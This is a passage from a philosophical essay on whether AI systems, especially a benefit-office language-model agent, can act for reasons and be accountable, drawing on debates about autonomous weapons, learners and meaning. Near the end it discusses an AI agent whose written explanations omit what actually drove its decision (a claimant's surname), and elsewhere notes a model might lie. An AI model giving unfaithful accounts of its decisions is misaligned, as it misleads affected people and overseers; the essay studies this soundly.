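Each of these can fail while the others hold. Only receptivity fails if an official has the delusion that claimants' letters are coded messages to her. She would act on good cause if she saw any, but she can't see it in a letter about a sick child. Only reactivity fails if a compulsion forces her to clear every file in her tray. She reads the hospital's note and knows she ought to stop and ring, but nothing could make her put the file aside.

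A mechanism can respond to reasons without being the agent's own. Kozlovski lists drugs, manipulation and brainwashing as possible causes. In a thought experiment by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists manipulate a man called Plum into committing a murder. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that Plum isn't responsible if they intervene directly at the time, because the mechanism isn't his own. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible, however, if they only designed him at the start of his life. On this view, being designed does not by itself excuse an agent.

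The theory is most vulnerable in requiring only weak reactivity. Alfred Mele imagines a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, though he would run out if the house caught fire. His mechanism is weakly reactive, so he seems to count as responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza defend the condition by claiming that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to act differently, it can react to any.

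The colleague with no concern for others makes this hard to believe. If he can't see the family's loss as counting against anything, he isn't receptive to moral reasons, so he isn't responsible under the theory. If he sees that it counts but never acts on such reasons, his interest in bonuses is enough to make him reactive, so he is responsible. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems in psychopaths. If that is right, his reacting to a bonus doesn't show that he could have reacted to the prospect of a family losing its home.

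Whatever we conclude about the prejudiced official, he is moderately reasons-responsive, as are many people who make bad decisions. The theory is about who is responsible and was not meant as a test for choosing officials.

### Whether moral judgement fits into rules

Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets after someone launches them, have thought hardest about what it takes to be fit to decide. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two separate arguments against these weapons. The first three steps below follow the version of one of these arguments in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), and the last two connect it to war.

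1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, that is, reducible to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides whom to kill in war must be able to exercise moral judgement.
5. So a machine should not decide whom to kill in war.

They support the second step by citing John McDowell, who thought that however subtle a code of conduct was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. The benefit office would run into this problem if it tried to define "good cause". It might list illness, funerals and cancelled trains, and then hear from a woman who missed her review because she was helping a stranger who had collapsed at the bus stop. If it added "helping in an emergency", it would have to define an emergency. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that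 moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Even some philosophers who base ethics on rules, such as Brad Hooker, say that telling whether a rule applies takes judgement.

The first step is harder to defend. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can learn from a large set of sample cases, so nobody has to write the principles down. This was a reasonable objection in 2015, and it is stronger now that people build language models in much this way. McDowell's point is about rules that someone could state and apply mechanically. It gives no reason to think that a very long calculation, which nobody could read as a set of moral rules, must go wrong in the same way. A defender who replied that a trained model still only carries out instructions, since it runs on a computer, would be changing the meaning of "codifiable". The argument therefore doesn't rule out moral judgement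 in a trained model, though this doesn't show that any model has it.

Purves and colleagues also distinguish moral mistakes from empirical ones, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, and practical ones, such as firing too late. They concede that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions uses invented numbers to show the difficulty this creates. Suppose a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. It is then hard to insist on using the soldier for his moral judgement alone.

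### The soldier who kept the rules

Their other argument is meant to show what would still be wrong with the machine. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) thinks the argument is unsound but explains that it applies even to weapons that make moral decisions as well as people do.

1. Someone who decides to kill a person in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
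2. Acting for a reason requires either a suitable belief and desire or an attitude of taking something to be a reason.
3. A machine has neither.
4. So a machine cannot act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right ones.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

The third step depends on what goes on inside machines, and in particular on whether such states require consciousness. The argument is interesting because of its first step, which is supported by the example of a racist soldier. He hates an ethnic group and would like to murder its members, but he knows he wouldn't get away with it. Then a country populated mainly by that group invades his own. He enlists and kills many enemy soldiers. He never attacks a civilian or uses more force than the law of war allows, but he kills each one out of hatred.

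Most people will think there is something wrong with a soldier killing out of hatred, even if he breaks no rule and his side's cause is just. The just war tradition offers some support for this view, since Augustine and Aquinas both cared about soldiers' state of mind when they fight. But a machine feels no hatred, so Purves and colleagues also compare it to a sociopath who can't appreciate moral reasons. They accept that a few sociopaths will get into any army. But a government that deliberately recruited them in large numbers would be doing something much worse, and they think deploying autonomous weapons widely would resemble this.

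An obvious objection is that a soldier shot by a conscientious enemy is no better off for the enemy's good motive. The family can pay the same rent whether an official continues their benefit out of fairness or because she is bored and that form is quicker. Madock (2024) argues in *Robot warfare* that minimising harm to human beings matters most in war. He imagines a war that nations have agreed to fight entirely with machines, in a zone without people, and objects that the existing arguments would forbid even this. That case doesn't seem to count against requiring the right reasons for killing, because no one is killed in it, but his general view is harder to set aside.

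Part of the reply is that people care about more than the harm done to them, as Strawson's example of the trodden hand shows. But a machine that acts for no reasons shows its victims no contempt. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom first made the argument, admit that it "cuts both ways". If most soldiers kill from evil motives, they say, a concern about wrong reasons would count in favour of replacing them with machines. In *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, Young (2022) argues that only ideal soldiers would be preferable to machines on this ground, since ordinary troops are likely but not certain to act for the right reason, and that machines might save more lives than even ideal soldiers would.

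Someone who cares only about results also has a reason to care about motives, because good conduct from a poor motive tends to stop when circumstances change. The racist soldier obeys the law of war while it lets him kill the people he hates, but we wouldn't want him guarding prisoners. Kant's shopkeeper was equally reliable until the tourist came in. The same concern is a reason to ask why an official or a machine has behaved well so far. But it is a reason to test them in new circumstances, and if they still behaved well there, it would no longer be a reason to ask about their motives.

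The same argument seems to count against driverless cars, which most people would welcome if they were safer than human drivers. Purves and colleagues answer that such cars would be better because they would make fewer empirical and practical mistakes, such as failing to see a cyclist or braking late. Their objection is to machines making life-or-death decisions. It would apply to a car that had to choose between two lives, but it could be outweighed by all the deaths that the car prevents. A car might face such a choice occasionally, whereas an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill whenever it carries out its task.

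They accept the same consequence for weapons. A landmine that could recognise and spare civilians would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because it would select its victims. They still think it would be better in one respect, because it would spare civilians. So the argument supports at most a weaker version of step 5 of the accountability argument, on which there is a strong presumption against leaving weighty decisions to something that can't act for reasons, but saving enough lives could defeat that presumption.

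### Remorse and punishment

Robert Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of accountability. As Madock reports it, Sparrow argues that a machine can't be responsible, because to hold someone responsible we must be able to punish them, and punishment has to make them suffer. We could frustrate a machine's aims, remove some of its abilities or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless it suffered.

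Sparrow and Flenady (2025) add in *The Testimony Gap* that something can be responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse, of it being a proper object of punishment, and of ourselves feeling remorse for having blamed it unjustly. They present these as claims about what the concepts mean. To tell remorse from irritation at being caught, we rely on a person's face and tone of voice, and they think the distinction has no meaning where such judgements are impossible in principle. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse.

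The argument about faces is the weakest part, and its proponents acknowledge that the details are controversial. Someone with complete facial paralysis who speaks through a synthesiser can be sorry for what she did. Her friends can tell from what she says, what she does next, and how long it troubles her. Sparrow could reply that her friends understand her because they already know what human remorse is like. That may be true, but then her face isn't what makes her responsible.

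Another reply is that blame has uses besides making people suffer. When the manager tells the official what was wrong with her decision, she may decide the next one better, and if she doesn't, taking her off the files will protect other families. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* applies this to machines, arguing that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and will need to respond appropriately when people blame them. Sparrow and Flenady's view allows for some of this, since they connect suffering with punishment "as opposed to rehabilitation". So the disagreement is partly about whether correction is enough for accountability.

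Correction and protection don't seem to be enough. The official's manager can correct the six-year-old too, and can protect families from her by locking the stamp in a drawer. As Wallace objected to Smart, this leaves out the attitude involved in blame. The family want the official to understand what she did to them and to mind about it. But that doesn't show that she has to be penalised. If she saw how unfair she had been, apologised and put it right, few people would say she hadn't been held to account because nobody had docked her pay.

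Remorse therefore looks closer to what matters than punishment does, and a person can be punished without feeling remorse. The office can punish the colleague with no concern for others because he would hate to lose his bonus, but he will never be sorry for what happened to the family.

Meeting Sparrow's conditions would also create a problem, because a machine that could suffer from a penalty could also suffer from its work. Jenkins and Purves (2016) discuss machines that decide, among other things, how to distribute benefits and burdens in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*. Robots seem likely to lack capacities such as empathy, which people rely on in moral decisions. If robots became intelligent enough to have these capacities, they might also have moral standing, and it would be troubling to create them just to do our bidding.

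### Authority to decide

Motives, judgement and remorse do not explain what is wrong with the headteacher's decision. Traditional lists of the conditions for a just war also treat authority separately. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) lists legitimate authority alongside just cause and right intent. A private citizen who started a war for a just cause and with the right intent would still lack the authority to start it.

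Authority differs from the other conditions because other people can confer it. If the council appointed the headteacher, she would have everything she needs to decide the case, though nothing about her mind would have changed. She would also acquire duties, such as following the rules on evidence and hearing the family before deciding against them. The families who depend on the office never agreed to let just any sensible person make decisions about their rent, but they can at least complain to the council about whom it appoints.

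The council may not be free to give authority to anyone or anything it likes. Skerker and colleagues argue that soldiers' authority to attack the enemy can't be given to machines. On their account, combatants give up the right not to be attacked, but only to other agents who can reason about moral considerations and understand the value of human life. They believe that artificial agents can't understand that value because such agents have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. A person can't transfer his duties and privileges to something incapable of bearing them, so a soldier can't transfer his privilege of targeting the enemy to a machine. Skerker and colleagues offer this argument mainly to explain why so many people find autonomous weapons repugnant, and they take no position on whether it outweighs the lives that the weapons might save.

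The principle about transfer is also plausible outside war. If the council voted unanimously to put the official's daughter in charge of housing benefit, the vote would not give her authority over anyone's home, because she couldn't take on the duty to treat claimants fairly, though the headteacher could. A vote to put a machine in charge would give it authority only if it could already take on that duty.

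## Whether machines can act for reasons

To treat claimants fairly, an official has to act on considerations such as a child's illness. Whether a machine can do this depends on the machine and on how much acting for a reason requires. A modest test requires the machine to represent a consideration, be guided by it, and act differently if the consideration is different. A more demanding test also requires the machine to treat the consideration as favouring the act and be able to assess it.

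### A thermostat, a rule and a learner

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch, and the boiler comes on. In a warmer room the switch would have stayed open. The strip may even represent the temperature. Many philosophers say that an inner state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). A candle under the thermostat would make the strip misrepresent the room's temperature, at least judged by what its designers meant it to do.

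The thermostat does worse on guidance by reasons. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes agents as systems moved by reasons, which would act differently if they "knew" that the world worked differently. If a plumber connected the boiler so badly that it blew cold air, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, whereas a person who wanted to be warm would turn it off.

The benefits program sends its letter when the attendance box is empty. The box represents attendance, at least to the clerks who fill it in, and a tick would have prevented the letter. But if a fault left every box in the district empty, an official would suspect the fault, whereas the program would send everybody the letter. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung denies that a pocket calculator, a similar case, has goals, because there is no state of affairs that it keeps seeking or maintaining. The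 modest test doesn't specify how many rules about faults and sick children programmers would have to add to turn a set of triggers into guidance, though each rule would be there because a programmer had thought of the case.

A system that learns by reinforcement doesn't need someone to anticipate each case. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after some of them, and adjusts itself so that high rewards become more likely. A "model-free" system learns how good each action tends to be in each situation, without representing what the action brings about. A "model-based" system learns what tends to follow from each action and how valuable each result is, and uses both to choose an action.

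Suppose a council trains a model-free system and a model-based system on simulated claims and rewards them for keeping rent arrears low. The model-free system learns that ringing the family tends to go well when the attendance box is empty. The model-based system represents that a call will probably bring the family in next week, and that stopping the payment will probably put them in debt. If it learns that the telephones are down, it can immediately switch to sending a letter. The model-free system may have to make several useless calls first, rather like Jess driving to the hospital after her father has gone home. Psychologists look for the same difference in animals by teaching them to press a lever for food and then making the food unappealing. An animal that presses to get the food stops, but one that presses out of habit carries on for a while.

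The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that model-based learners act for reasons. Dung quotes him as saying that they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act on the basis of those facts. Butlin seems to be right if the modest test is the correct one. Dung accepts his description of the machines but thinks it shows only that they have goals in a fairly demanding sense. For Dung, reasons have to belong to the agent as a whole. A tennis player's brain calculates how to move her arm, but she can't reflect on these calculations or experience them, so they aren't her reasons.

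This objection works well for the tennis player, who has other thoughts that are plainly hers. It is harder to apply to a simple learner, which may have nothing beyond its calculations for reasons to belong to. One could conclude that the calculations are its reasons, or that it has none.

The council's learner doesn't pass the demanding test. It ranks actions, which is a little like treating facts as favouring them, but it can't assess whether low arrears are worth pursuing. If the easiest way to reduce arrears were to drive the poorest tenants out of the district, it couldn't treat that as an objection.

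*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposes adding moral reasons to a learner of this kind. In its example, an agent moves around a grid and can pull a person out of the water in a neighbouring square. A separate module filters out any action that the best reasons don't support, and people can improve the module by criticising what the agent does. Such an agent might rescue people reliably, but it isn't obvious that it would do so for the right reason. Suppose Kant's shopkeeper hires an honest assistant who stops him whenever he is about to short-change a child. If we consider the shop as a whole, the child gets her change because the money is hers, but the shopkeeper himself still acts for the sake of his business.

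### The language-model agent

Developers build a language model by training a large network to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, and often train it to work through problems in writing before answering. In use, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the benefit office, some of the text consists of commands that other programs carry out, such as opening a file or stopping a payment.

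Dung rates plain language models low on autonomy and efficacy because they wait for a prompt and only produce text. The office's agent does better on both because, once someone starts it, it works through the files and stops payments by itself. But the attendance program also stops payments by itself, so this doesn't bear on whether the agent acts for reasons.

To pass the modest test, the agent would have to represent the fact that the family missed the appointment and be guided by it. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers test for this kind of thing, using grammar as an example. Researchers train a simple classifier to tell from a language model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Then they erase that information and see whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. If it does, the model was using the information, not merely encoding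 it. In principle, researchers could look for a representation of the missed appointment in the same way, and they would learn more than by editing the file and running the agent again.

The agent also produces text that looks like what the demanding test requires. It can write that a hospital visit would outweigh a missed appointment, ask whether a note is genuine, and reverse its decision when somebody objects. But Millière and Buckner report evidence that the soundness of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is correct. The paragraph in the family's file is therefore weak evidence that the agent assessed anything.

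### Borrowed meaning

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models can't be morally responsible and that reasons don't guide what they produce. In his view, responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to a course of action. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to take its actions as its own. He thinks language models can meet neither condition.

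The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the philosophers' word for being *about* something. If you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog without anyone else having to interpret it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. You are mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words are like a thermometer's reading, because the model has learned how words go with other words without any contact with what they are about.

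But people often talk about things they know only through words. The official can think about the family even though she has only read their file. Millière and Buckner discuss several philosophers who argue that a model's words can refer to things in much the same way, by inheriting their reference from the people who wrote its training text. This may well be true, but it doesn't weaken the argument much, because the sentences in a book also refer to things without the book thinking about them.

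A better reply is to explain what distinguishes a mistake from a malfunction. A frog that snaps at flies will sometimes snap at a bee. On one common view, the frog has misrepresented the bee as a fly, whether or not anyone interprets it that way, because evolution selected the relevant brain state for catching flies. Training also selects some of a model's internal states because they help with a task, so perhaps a model can be mistaken too.

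The first stage of training selects states that help predict text, and a state could do that without being about the world. Mollo and Millière, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, think later training can make up for this by rewarding factually accurate answers. If so, the office's agent could be wrong about whether the family attended in the same way the official could. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physical and takes no position on what it consists in, so it is difficult for him to rule out this possibility by describing how a model is built.

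He also infers a lot from the fact that developers train models to predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". Pupils whose school rewards only exam marks may still learn more than how to get them.

The title of Keshet's paper refers to the last stage of producing a token. The software usually samples, picking tokens at random but favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Keshet says that this randomness is no substitute for choice, as the example of the official who tossed a coin for each file shows. But engineers can turn the randomness off and always take the most probable token. If the agent then stops the family's payment, something about the file made that outcome the most probable, and the missed appointment may have been a consideration that guided the agent. Sampling matters much more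 if the agent stops the payment in half of its runs on the same file, because the decision is then very like the official's coin toss.

Some philosophers would say that Keshet is looking for something that people don't have either. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we often predict a thing's behaviour by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them, which he called taking the "intentional stance". For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves much more easily by assuming that it wants to capture our queen than by tracing its circuits. Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs and desires. Keshet replies that the stance explains how we anticipate a system's behaviour, but doesn't show that the system's states mean anything to it.

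The stance is also an imprecise way to find out someone's reasons. Someone who assumed that Kant's shopkeeper wants to be fair could predict his behaviour correctly for years, until the tourist came in. Dung accepts that the stance can reveal real patterns of behaviour and uses it to identify a minimal kind of goal, but he thinks acting for reasons requires more.

Keshet is more convincing about commitment. He points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but we can confront them about it later. We can't confront an agent about what it said in an earlier conversation unless somebody gives it a memory of its earlier decisions, even if its words are as meaningful as ours.

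### Whether a reason has to matter

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that behave exactly as moral people do but feel nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable without pleasure, guilt or sympathy. She thinks these creatures would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are a more limited version of them. In one of her examples, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. For the robot, she says, the person's struggle is an instruction rather than a reason. The robot has no desire to help and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

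Véliz's key premise is that a moral reason has to matter to whoever acts on it, and that nothing can matter to something that doesn't feel. Véliz uses this to reject James Moor's distinction between "explicit" ethical agents, which act *from* ethics and not merely in accordance with it, and "full" ethical agents, which are also conscious. If Véliz is right, any explicit ethical agent must also be a full one.

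Part of her case is out of date. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only programme it one way or another. People now often change language models' answers by arguing with them, though bad arguments sometimes work too.

The premise itself is harder to assess. Véliz says that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain, but someone born unable to feel pain can surely refuse to break a stranger's arm because it would hurt him. She still knows what fear and grief are like, so she isn't a counterexample to the broader claim that moral understanding requires feeling something. Dung defines agency without mentioning consciousness, partly because consciousness is hard to detect, but he admits that acting for reasons may turn out to require it.

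This argument covers only moral reasons, so an unfeeling agent might still act on the fact that the family missed an appointment. That would be of limited use to the benefit office, because most of the moral reasons arise in deciding what counts as good cause.

In *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff argues that present AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our form of life, rather than because they lack feelings. A form of life, an idea he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is roughly the background of shared activities and reactions that gives our words their sense. For example, people learn what it is to let someone down partly by being let down themselves. Graff argues that AI systems won't share our form of life in the foreseeable future either.

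One might object that language models have learned from an immense record of human life, and that people now work and argue with them every day. But someone can study a village's records for years without living there, and the agent doesn't need a home. The official's daughter has never had to pay rent, though, and she already seems to have some moral reasons. So it is unclear how much of a form of life one has to share to have moral reasons.

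Graff separately asks whether a machine could be "functionally moral", that is, respond to what matters morally in a situation even if it has no moral reasons. He doubts that we could trust a machine to do this across a wide range of situations, because no one has managed to put the skill of seeing what matters into rules. He thinks it might be feasible in a limited domain, and he develops a formal model to help. The model treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. It also attaches numbers to premises and rules so that several reasons can add up. For example, a missed appointment might by default support stopping a payment, but having a child in hospital could outweigh it. He also sketches how a system could learn the numbers from examples.

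Graff also argues that neither of the main accounts of motivating reasons lets us attribute such reasons to AI systems, so explaining their outputs in those terms is misleading. If motivating reasons are beliefs and desires, as Davidson thought, this conclusion holds only if machines have no beliefs or desires. If they are the considerations themselves, as Dancy thinks, it holds only if machines can't act in the light of a consideration. Butlin would say that a model-based learner already acts in this way.

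### Whether a machine can offer a reason

The family want the decision-maker to give its reasons as well as have them. Sparrow and Flenady draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that machines can't do this. Brandom thinks claims get their meaning from a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that a thing is made of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and other people may ask her to defend what she said. She also commits herself to acting accordingly. If a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab his favourite toy and run, he hasn't grasped what he is saying.

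Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell, but the parrot hasn't claimed anything. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine's output is like the squawk until a person vouches for it and becomes answerable for it.

They acknowledge that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured and can't be green at the same time, which the parrot can't do. They answer that ChatGPT couldn't stop at a red light, or be held responsible if it failed to. But driverless cars do stop at red lights, and a language-model agent can act on what it writes, so their answer depends mostly on the claim about responsibility.

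Their main argument has the following steps.

1. To assert something, or offer it as a reason, is an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything or offer reasons.

The argument is not circular as Sparrow and Flenady use it. They take the second step as a premise, say that any good ground for it will do, and draw a conclusion about when we may rely on what machines tell us. But using their conclusion to show that machines aren't accountable would be circular. The family would be told that the agent can't answer for its decision because it can't offer reasons, and that it can't offer reasons because it can't answer for anything.

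Avoiding the circle requires a ground, independent of responsibility, for saying that machines can't offer reasons. The parrot example suggests one. A parrot can't draw any conclusions from its own squawk, which is a good reason to deny that it makes claims. But that reason is much weaker for a machine that can spell out what follows from its words and act accordingly.

Brandom might accept the circle. He thinks people have the standing to make claims because they recognise one another as answerable for them, so people gain the ability to give reasons and the duty to answer for them together. On that view, nobody could establish whether a machine gives reasons without also working out whether it is accountable.

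### The robot that left the dishes

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, thinks a machine could be an agent without any special inner ingredient. When someone holds her breath to stop her hiccups, we can explain this by what happened in her nervous system or by her reasons, since she had heard that it works and thought it was worth a try. A hiccup or a mosquito's bite has only the first kind of explanation. For Hooker, behaviour is an action if we can also reasonably explain it by reasons the agent puts forward for it.

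In Hooker's example, a household robot doesn't do the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that washing up would make this worse. It knows about the rust because a mechanic found it at a check-up and advised the robot to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she could predict everything it does from its program. He seems right about prediction. The official can still decide a file for a reason even if her manager knows exactly what she will decide.

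But someone can give a reason without having acted on it, as the council's lawyer did with the family's savings. The robot might cite rust when a timer was keeping it away from the sink. Hooker requires the attribution to be reasonable, so he could check whether the robot still avoids the dishes once it has its coating. If it does, rust probably wasn't its reason. The evidence would then come from what the robot would do in different circumstances, as in the modest test, and much less from what it says.

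Hooker's theory also poses a problem for holding machines accountable. He argues that the reasoning behind unethical behaviour is incoherent, so such behaviour isn't action. It would follow that the official who stopped the payment because of a surname didn't act for a reason, even though the family would blame her precisely for relying on the surname. Hooker suggests that ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility.

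Dung thinks it is often unhelpful to ask simply whether a machine is an agent. He describes five dimensions of agency: goals, autonomy, efficacy, planning and "intentionality", by which he means the ability to act for reasons. A system can be high on one and low on another. A system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and then endorse or reject them. Its beliefs must be separate enough from its goals that it can combine the same information with different goals, and it must revise them when it gets new evidence. Dung offers these conditions, which are close to the demanding test, as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. He thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future model-based learners have beliefs in this sense, but his examples of beings that act for reasons are humans and perhaps intelligent animals.

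If acting for reasons comes in degrees, step 4 of the accountability argument needs a threshold, which could be higher for weightier decisions. Parents do something like this when they let a child choose her coat years before they let her choose her school.

### Signs of commitment

Dung's conditions would be hard to apply without some way to tell what a machine believes. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that anyone will have one in the foreseeable future. He points out that methods for finding beliefs in a model's internal activity have failed even on simple negations of the sentences they were trained on. The probability that a model will say something is no better a guide, because a model with aims of its own might be lying.

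Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a behavioural test for whether a system is committed to a norm. Commitment is more than a tendency to comply, because a committed person who breaks the norm will accept criticism and try to do better. In the test, the experimenter picks a goal and changes the constraints on the system, such as its time, memory or energy. The system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the goal if it still pursues the goal as well as the new constraints allow, changing its strategy where necessary. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to the goal.

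The constraints under which a system fails to keep a commitment show how strong that commitment is. Someone who would eat meat only if she were starving on a desert island is more committed to veganism than someone who would also eat it to be polite. Fleig-Goldstein also compares two people who would both eat meat on the island. One thinks it would still be wrong, while the other thinks starvation is a fair exception. If a drug gave them both more grit, the first might hold out but the second would still eat, so an experimenter could tell them apart by their behavior.

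Suppose the benefit office wants to know whether its agent is committed to hearing families before stopping their payments. The office could take away the agent's telephone, double its files, or give it access to an interpreter. A committed agent would write instead of phoning, postpone decisions when it ran out of time, and use the interpreter where needed, while the attendance program would carry on as before.

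The office would learn a lot from this, but perhaps not that the agent was committed. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system can be committed to any end, including winning at chess. A chess program that adapted well enough to less time or more memory would then count as committed to winning, though it might be unable to criticise itself for a careless loss. The tests might also fail to identify the colleague who works for his bonus. As long as the office paid him for keeping families housed, he would overcome every obstacle, and the experimenters would discover his motive only if they thought to change the bonus. A machine might similarly pursue something that happened to coincide with the goal in every test.

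Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, claims that current language models show some reasons-responsiveness. She starts from functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. Keshet objects that having the same inputs and outputs as a person doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists usually also consider the causal roles of states inside the system, so this objection doesn't fully answer Sekatskaya.

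Her evidence is that developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that these aims often conflict. When a friend asks for our opinion of his mediocre novel, for example, no fixed rule settles how much truth to tell him, so she thinks a model that handles such requests must weigh what honesty and helpfulness require in each case. To do this, it has to track its users' reasons, and she asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. She adds that animals had to be able to start acting before they could reason, whereas a language model can reason at length but does nothing until someone prompts it.

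However, a con artist tracks his victims' reasons very well without treating their interests as reasons for him to act. So even if a model tracks what users want, it may or may not treat any of this as a reason to act.

Sekatskaya's standard is also quite low. She requires only that in some possible situation the system would see a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza thought this too weak because it allows strange patterns of response to reasons. For example, an agent that accepted a child's illness as good cause only when the parents wrote in fluent English would meet her standard but be unfit to handle claims. Sekatskaya places current models only partway along a spectrum of agency, and thinks full agency would also require a lasting memory, a stable character and the ability to act unprompted.

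### What the facts about machines could settle

Some of these disagreements would remain even if both sides had a complete and readable account of how a given machine works. Butlin and Dung already agree about what model-based learners do, but they disagree about what acting for a reason is. Véliz and those who think an unfeeling machine could act for moral reasons disagree about this too, so proof that a machine felt nothing would not settle their dispute.

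The dispute between Keshet and Sekatskaya is partly about how machines work and partly about meaning. If the account showed that a model's tactful answers came from thousands of unconnected habits, she would have to give up much of her case. If it showed the agent combining the missed appointment with other things it had learned about the family and revising its decision to fit, he could no longer say that it merely followed statistical correlations. He could still say that none of this meant anything to the agent. Graff's doubts also have two parts. We could test whether a machine notices what matters in unfamiliar cases, but such a test would not tell us whether it has to share our form of life.

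People may also disagree because they have different systems in mind. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. A frame might, for example, settle where the system ends. The thermostat on its own will run a miswired boiler all night, but the thermostat together with the engineer who services it would correct the fault. In the benefit office, someone has to decide whether the agent includes its written instructions. If it does, the rule about missed appointments is part of the agent; otherwise, the rule is something the agent read and might have questioned.

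The family can object to the letter before all of this is settled. Hooker and Keshet disagree about almost everything else here, but both could accept that the missed appointment was not the agent's reason for stopping the payment if it played no part in producing the decision, however well the agent wrote about it.

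## What experiments show about the reasons language models give

The office's agent wrote that it had stopped the family's payment because they missed their review and did not contact the office. An experimenter can ask whether the missed appointment guided the decision, and whether the agent's explanation reports whatever did guide it. The explanation is faithful if it does. For written reasoning, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps match the reasoning the model used.

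The answers to these questions can differ. If the agent acted on the missed appointment but cited the family's savings in its explanation, a consideration guided its decision even though the explanation was unfaithful.

### Changing the surname

The basic method is to change one feature of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that feature. Suppose the experimenter runs the agent a hundred times on the family's file, because sampling can produce different decisions from the same text, and then another hundred times with only the surname changed. In this invented example, the agent stops the payment 70 times under the real surname and 40 times under the new one. The new surname might be unusual in some way she hasn't thought of, so she should try several others too. If the gap remains, the surname is affecting the agent's decisions.

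She then reads the 70 explanations. If they all cite the missed appointment and none mentions the surname, they leave out something that affected the decisions. The missed appointment can't explain the gap in decisions between the two versions of the file, because it is the same in both.

The missed appointment may still have mattered. To find out, she ticks the attendance box and runs the agent again under both surnames. If the agent now never stops the payment, the missed appointment was a large part of why it did so before, and its explanations were incomplete but not invented. If it stops the payment just as often as before, the missed appointment probably had no effect.

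The family would learn less about their own letter than they might hope. On these figures, about 40 of the 70 decisions would probably have gone against them under the other surname too, and the experimenter can't tell which 40.

### Hints that go unmentioned

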